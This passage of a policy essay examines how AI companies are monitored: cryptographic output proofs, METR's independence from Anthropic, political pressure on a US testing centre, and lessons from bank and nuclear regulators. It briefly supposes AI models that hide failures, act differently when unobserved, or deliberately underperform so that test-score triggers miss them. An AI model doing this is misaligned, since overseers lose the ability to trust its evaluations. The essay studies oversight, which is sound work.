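FlashProve has a weakness even as a check on answers. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that it proves the output of a simplified model that calculates in whole numbers, while companies serve models that use faster, less exact arithmetic. The two models can produce different outputs in long answers, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. When that happens, an honest company cannot produce a proof, and the failure reveals a little about the model's hidden calculations.

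Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking samples of the arithmetic the company actually ran. This would avoid the simplified model, but under the default settings a company could replace just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times the resources.

The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's collaborators used the proof-checking language Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match.

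Even a flawless proof would show only that a particular model produced a particular answer. It would not show that the answer was true, that the model was safe, or that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. The company could also have a much stronger model that the proof doesn't cover. METR, for example, wanted to know how fast Anthropic's best internal models were improving and why. A company could use proofs to show that a secret model had earned a certain benchmark score, but not that the model was its best or that AI had sped up the research behind it.

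*NanoZK* (2026) notes that a system of this type hides the model from the auditor but does not hide the auditor's questions from the company. An evaluator with confidential test questions would reveal each one by asking it, and the company could train its next model on them.

Proofs about training would be more useful for enforcing limits on development. Rules based on training compute rely on companies to report their own figures. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that cryptography could remove the need to trust those reports. In Shavit's scheme for checking training runs, inspectors repeat parts of the training, which requires someone to handle the data and weights. A cryptographic proof could avoid exposing them, but it would cover only the runs a developer declared.

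### Records that nobody keeps

Monitoring can also lead companies to produce less evidence. A company that fears exposure or lawsuits can avoid tests that might embarrass it and write less down. If managers discuss a doubtful decision by phone, an evaluator who later reads the files will find fewer warning signs, although the danger is the same.

Thresholds also tempt companies to avoid measuring accurately. If a company must take expensive precautions once AI doubles its research speed, it has a reason to prefer a measurement method that shows a speedup of only 1.9 times. It may also stop measuring, or describe the gain in words that no one can compare with the threshold.

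There is little public evidence that monitoring has had these effects on AI companies, and such evidence would be hard to gather because missing records are hard to count. But other industries have the same incentive, and some have found ways to weaken it. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI companies might keep franker records if a regulator were more lenient about problems the companies had recorded and reported than about problems they had concealed.

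Evaluators can also rely on records that developers need for their own work. A company can hardly manage a training run lasting weeks without logs and saved copies of the model, so a legal duty to keep those records for several years would be difficult to evade without disrupting that work. The records would not include candid discussions, which a company can avoid putting in writing, such as whether to ignore what the logs showed.

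### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Some companies may hide their progress whether or not anyone monitors them. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that by default the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will remain secret for months. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. At the time, he guessed that companies announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected the gap to grow because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government order to stop.

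Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would be unsafe because only a few dozen people would judge whether the system could be trusted. They would be working in a hurry, and the system would try to hide some of its failures. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI more capable than people that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. If the AI did turn out to be safe, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else and would be strongly tempted to keep it.

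Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought that openness would intensify the race and that a careless or power-hungry developer would win it. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expects China's government to learn what is happening through spies, even if the American public doesn't know. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was hidden from Congress.

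He would have companies keep model weights secret so that terrorists could not get them. But once a company's models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results and a full argument for why its work was safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would be able to query the models it was using internally, under heavy monitoring, and employees could criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, and accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner.

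The security argument for secrecy is strongest for methods. A safety argument may be of little use to a competitor, but a description of an efficient training method could save the competitor years of work, and the disclosure can't be undone. It might also let a much smaller group build something dangerous. Kokotajlo's point about spies is weaker for methods, because spies can learn that a rival has a powerful system without learning how to build one. Soviet spies did obtain detailed bomb designs, but they needed well-placed informants, some of whom better security could have stopped.

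Kokotajlo is more convincing about capabilities and safety arguments. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace, including evidence from unreleased models, while the company's methods stayed private. But the two kinds of information overlap. To judge how long the acceleration will last, outsiders need to know about the bottlenecks, which Anthropic would not disclose.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that openness would do much about who holds power. The reader argued that if developers told the president about their system, the government could take control of it, and that humanity as a whole has no reliable way to decide what such a system should do. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same few people would still make the decisions, though many more outsiders could tell them they were wrong.

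## Who checks the monitors, and does anyone act on their findings?

Companies keep so much evidence private that the public often has to trust the few outsiders who have seen it. Those outsiders are harder to trust if they can't risk displeasing the company or government they depend on. Even honest and well-informed monitors achieve little if nobody acts on what they report.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

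Gyges published a detailed critique of METR's independence on September 16, 2026, four days after Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access. He first cites METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

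Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR has told journalists it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so he doubts METR could even record what Anthropic does. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which he says is worth millions of dollars.

Gyges also points to indirect links between METR's donors and Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. That programme got money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the funders expected the money to end up at METR, but says he can't prove it.

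The objection Gyges ranks last is the hardest to answer. METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. He says Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

METR has policies that address some of these points. It says it takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its funders include foundations, individuals and Britain's AISI, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. The RAND grant looks too small by comparison to give anyone control of the organisation. The new money should also help with staffing, though METR would still be tiny compared with Anthropic.

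METR's free use of companies' models is more of a concern. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, yet METR relies on this "significant" benefit for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company withdrew free access after a critical report, METR would have to pay a large bill or do less work. Donors or governments could remove this pressure by paying the market price for METR's model use.

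Gyges calls Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors "a malicious lie" and METR complicit for not correcting it. These accusations go well beyond his evidence, which shows that the comparison is poor but gives little indication of what Amodei intended. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement about its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR said it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Cotra, speaking for herself, still thinks that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse".

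METR's rights at Anthropic have improved since Gyges wrote. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto the review, though Anthropic did neither. By November, METR could at least tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something.

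Even with these rights, evaluators face pressure to stay on good terms with companies, and METR says this pressure influenced its spring assessment. An evaluator can report each finding honestly and still design a less demanding investigation than it would if companies had to take part.

### The rules for financial auditors

Under American law, an auditor's friendship with a client is a serious matter. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm Ernst & Young because one partner had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer and another had grown too close to a client's finance chief. The firm paid $9.3 million. Gyges is therefore right that the rules on personal ties are stricter for auditors than for METR, but the rules on payment are looser for auditors.

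| | Auditor of a listed American company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client, through its board's audit committee | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies |
| Shares in the client | Forbidden for the audit team | Contrary to Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators |
| Close personal ties | Can disqualify the auditor | METR reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest |
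| Time with one client | The lead partner must step aside after five years | No legal limit |
| Who checks the checker | A public oversight board, which Congress created in 2002 | No equivalent yet, though California is setting up a registry of AI auditors |
| If the client ends the work | It must announce this, disclose recent disagreements and hire a replacement | No law requires an announcement or a replacement |

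The last row matters most. A listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it must disclose the dismissal and appoint a replacement. A similar rule for AI companies would address much of Gyges's complaint that evaluators' access can be revoked, without giving evaluators any power over research.

Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should receive fair pay, as in more established industries. Fair pay would make evaluation less dependent on a few donors, but an evaluator that needs a company's next contract has a reason to be lenient. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with someone else assigning evaluators to companies.

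### The federal testing centre and the White House

A government monitor may have to please politicians, even though it doesn't have to please the companies it tests. The American testing office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

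The Associated Press followed in November with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the centre might soften or suppress its findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring it more attention and money.

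The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and its statement neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. The White House said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

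There is no public evidence that the White House has changed any of the centre's findings, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it had. Britain's AISI is also less likely to contradict an American result before a model goes on sale, now that the White House wants American officials to test new models first.

### How a monitor could favour or punish a company

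Officials could favour one company over another without falsifying a test. Suppose two developers submit equally risky models in the same week. The testing office could finish testing one in ten days and delay the other for two months. It could try harder to break one of them, or publish one company's failures while reporting the other's privately. It could also tell a favoured company how well its rival's unreleased model performs.

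The company that waited two months would struggle to prove bias, because an office with a small budget can blame a lack of staff. While testing is voluntary, the company could release its model anyway. If a law like the MONITOR Act required approval first, the delay could use up most of the model's useful life. Giving the office stronger powers to act on its findings therefore also makes political control of it more dangerous.

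Tax inspectors have faced this kind of pressure. In 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of hundreds of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters refused and locked the list in a safe. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for a president or White House staff to ask the service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Congress could give AI testers similar protection, and require them to finish each test by a deadline and apply the same tests to comparable models.

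### What Anthropic corrected

Companies do act on some findings, especially when the fix is easy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, and METR says Anthropic's published report dealt with many of the problems METR had raised.

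The public benefited by getting a better report. But Anthropic mostly had to change its wording, and METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. Acting on a finding is much harder when doing so would delay a product or cost a lot of money. Banking and nuclear power, the two industries that advocates of embedded evaluators cite most often, have both failed to act on such findings, even though their examiners had the legal authority that METR lacks.

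### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Supervisors had identified many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, according to the official review published that April by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In late 2021, Federal Reserve examiners found basic flaws in how the bank tested its ability to survive a rush of withdrawals. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they also noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. When the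 bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

Barr's review blames the bank's managers and directors first, but says supervisors also underestimated the danger and did not make the bank fix the problems they had found. In 2022 supervisors lowered their rating of the bank's management and began preparing an informal agreement requiring it to fix the problems. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed more than seven months later. Staff told the reviewers they had been under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the rules for banks of this size.

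The supervisors already had plenty of damaging information, so better access would not have solved this. They only documented and discussed each weakness while the bank kept growing. An evaluator at an AI company could easily do the same, keeping a long list of open recommendations while the company releases a new model every few months.

### Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors working on site at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, was holding back the reactor's pressurised water.

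For years, rust-coloured deposits had built up on the reactor, rust had clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and crews had repeatedly cleaned boric acid off the air coolers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the commission's inspectors knew of several of these signs but did not recognise what they meant. The commission considered the plant a good performer, so it asked fewer questions. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, had also misled the commission about its own inspections of the reactor.

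The commission had a chance to intervene in 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles. The commission asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant shut down for refuelling in the spring. The commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but then accepted a compromise date of February 16.

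In December 2002 the commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the commission seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the law let it close one if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The commission's chairman disputed the criticism. The commission's task force on lessons from the incident put more weight on the commission's failure to connect information it already had.

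At Davis-Besse, inspectors failed to understand the signs, and their superiors later hesitated to act on a known risk. More authority would not have helped with either problem, because the commission could already close the plant.

### Ways to make someone act

Proposals for AI include several ways of getting from a finding to a change in what a company does. They deal with different failures.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
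|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop a training run | A company refuses to fix a serious danger | Officials who wait for more proof, or use the power for political ends |
| Escalation to the board | Managers ignore a finding to meet a deadline | Directors who want the same deadline met |
| Escalation to government | The whole company refuses to act | Offices without the staff, power or will to respond |
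| Several competing monitors | One monitor overlooks or softens a problem | Shared blind spots, and companies that choose the most lenient |
| Public reports | A company or agency keeps a finding quiet | Redactions, and readers who can't compel anyone to act |
| Whistleblower channels | Monitors never see the evidence | Dangers that no employee has noticed or dares to report |
| Courts | Lies, broken legal duties and unlawful orders | Harm that happens before a judgement |

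A power to stop training would be more useful if the law also set how much evidence officials need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-week pause costs a company $28 million, and that evaluators see a 5% chance that continuing will cause $2 billion of damage. If the pause would prevent that damage, it saves $100 million on average, and it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1.4%. The inspector general thought the nuclear commission had demanded far more certainty than that. A law could allow a short pause on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence to extend it.

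Automatic triggers would leave officials less room to hesitate. American banking law requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. Silicon Valley Bank stayed above those levels because the rules didn't count its unrealised losses on bonds. An AI law that required a pause at a certain test score could fail in the same way if the test measured the wrong thing, or if a model deliberately underperformed.

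Taking a concern to the board works best when the directors don't know how bad things are. Barr's review found that Silicon Valley Bank's managers had not given its directors adequate information about risk, and that the directors had not held the managers accountable. Evaluators who can speak directly to the board could fix the lack of information. They can't do much if the directors understand the danger and still prefer to release the model. In that case, only someone outside the company can force a change.

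Competing monitors help only if a company can't choose among their answers. Suppose each of four evaluators has an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw. If all four have to publish, there is a 0.8% chance that they all miss it. But if the company can quietly hire the one least likely to object, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four would miss the flaw and give the company a clean report. Two of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo and Transluce, are studying different questions, so neither checks the other's work.

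Monitors can also share a weakness. California's banking regulator supervised Silicon Valley Bank alongside the Federal Reserve and later admitted that it, too, had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Monitors with different interests would be less likely to fail together. Anthropic is in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which another developer's agents recently attacked. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second evaluator can rerun a repeatable test to check the first evaluator's result.

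Public reports put pressure on monitors as well as companies. American bank examiners' findings are confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers did not know about its long list of problems, and neither they nor the press could ask why supervisors were taking so long to act. The usual argument for this secrecy is that disclosure can cause a bank run, and publishing the list might have set off Silicon Valley Bank's run earlier. That argument doesn't quite apply to AI companies, though publishing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. A monitor could publish the number of serious findings still open and how long each has been open, without describing them.

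Someone also has to check what a company removes from a report. For its 2025 review, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report and found the redactions reasonable. It considered their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR also got Anthropic to add some information about how the models differed.

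METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. A company hiding a complaint could answer no. At Davis-Besse, where the company misled its regulator, an employee who knew the reactor's condition could have told the regulator the truth. To correct false statements by AI companies, employees need to be able to contact evaluators directly, and legal protection needs to cover more than the safety staff included in California's law.

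Courts can punish this kind of deception, but slowly. FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the nuclear commission in 2001. Juries convicted two of its former engineers in 2007 and 2008. Courts may be more useful earlier, as a check on the monitors. If a company could quickly challenge an order to stop training, officials would have to show a judge their evidence. The order would need to stay in force during the challenge, or the company could finish the training run before the judge ruled.
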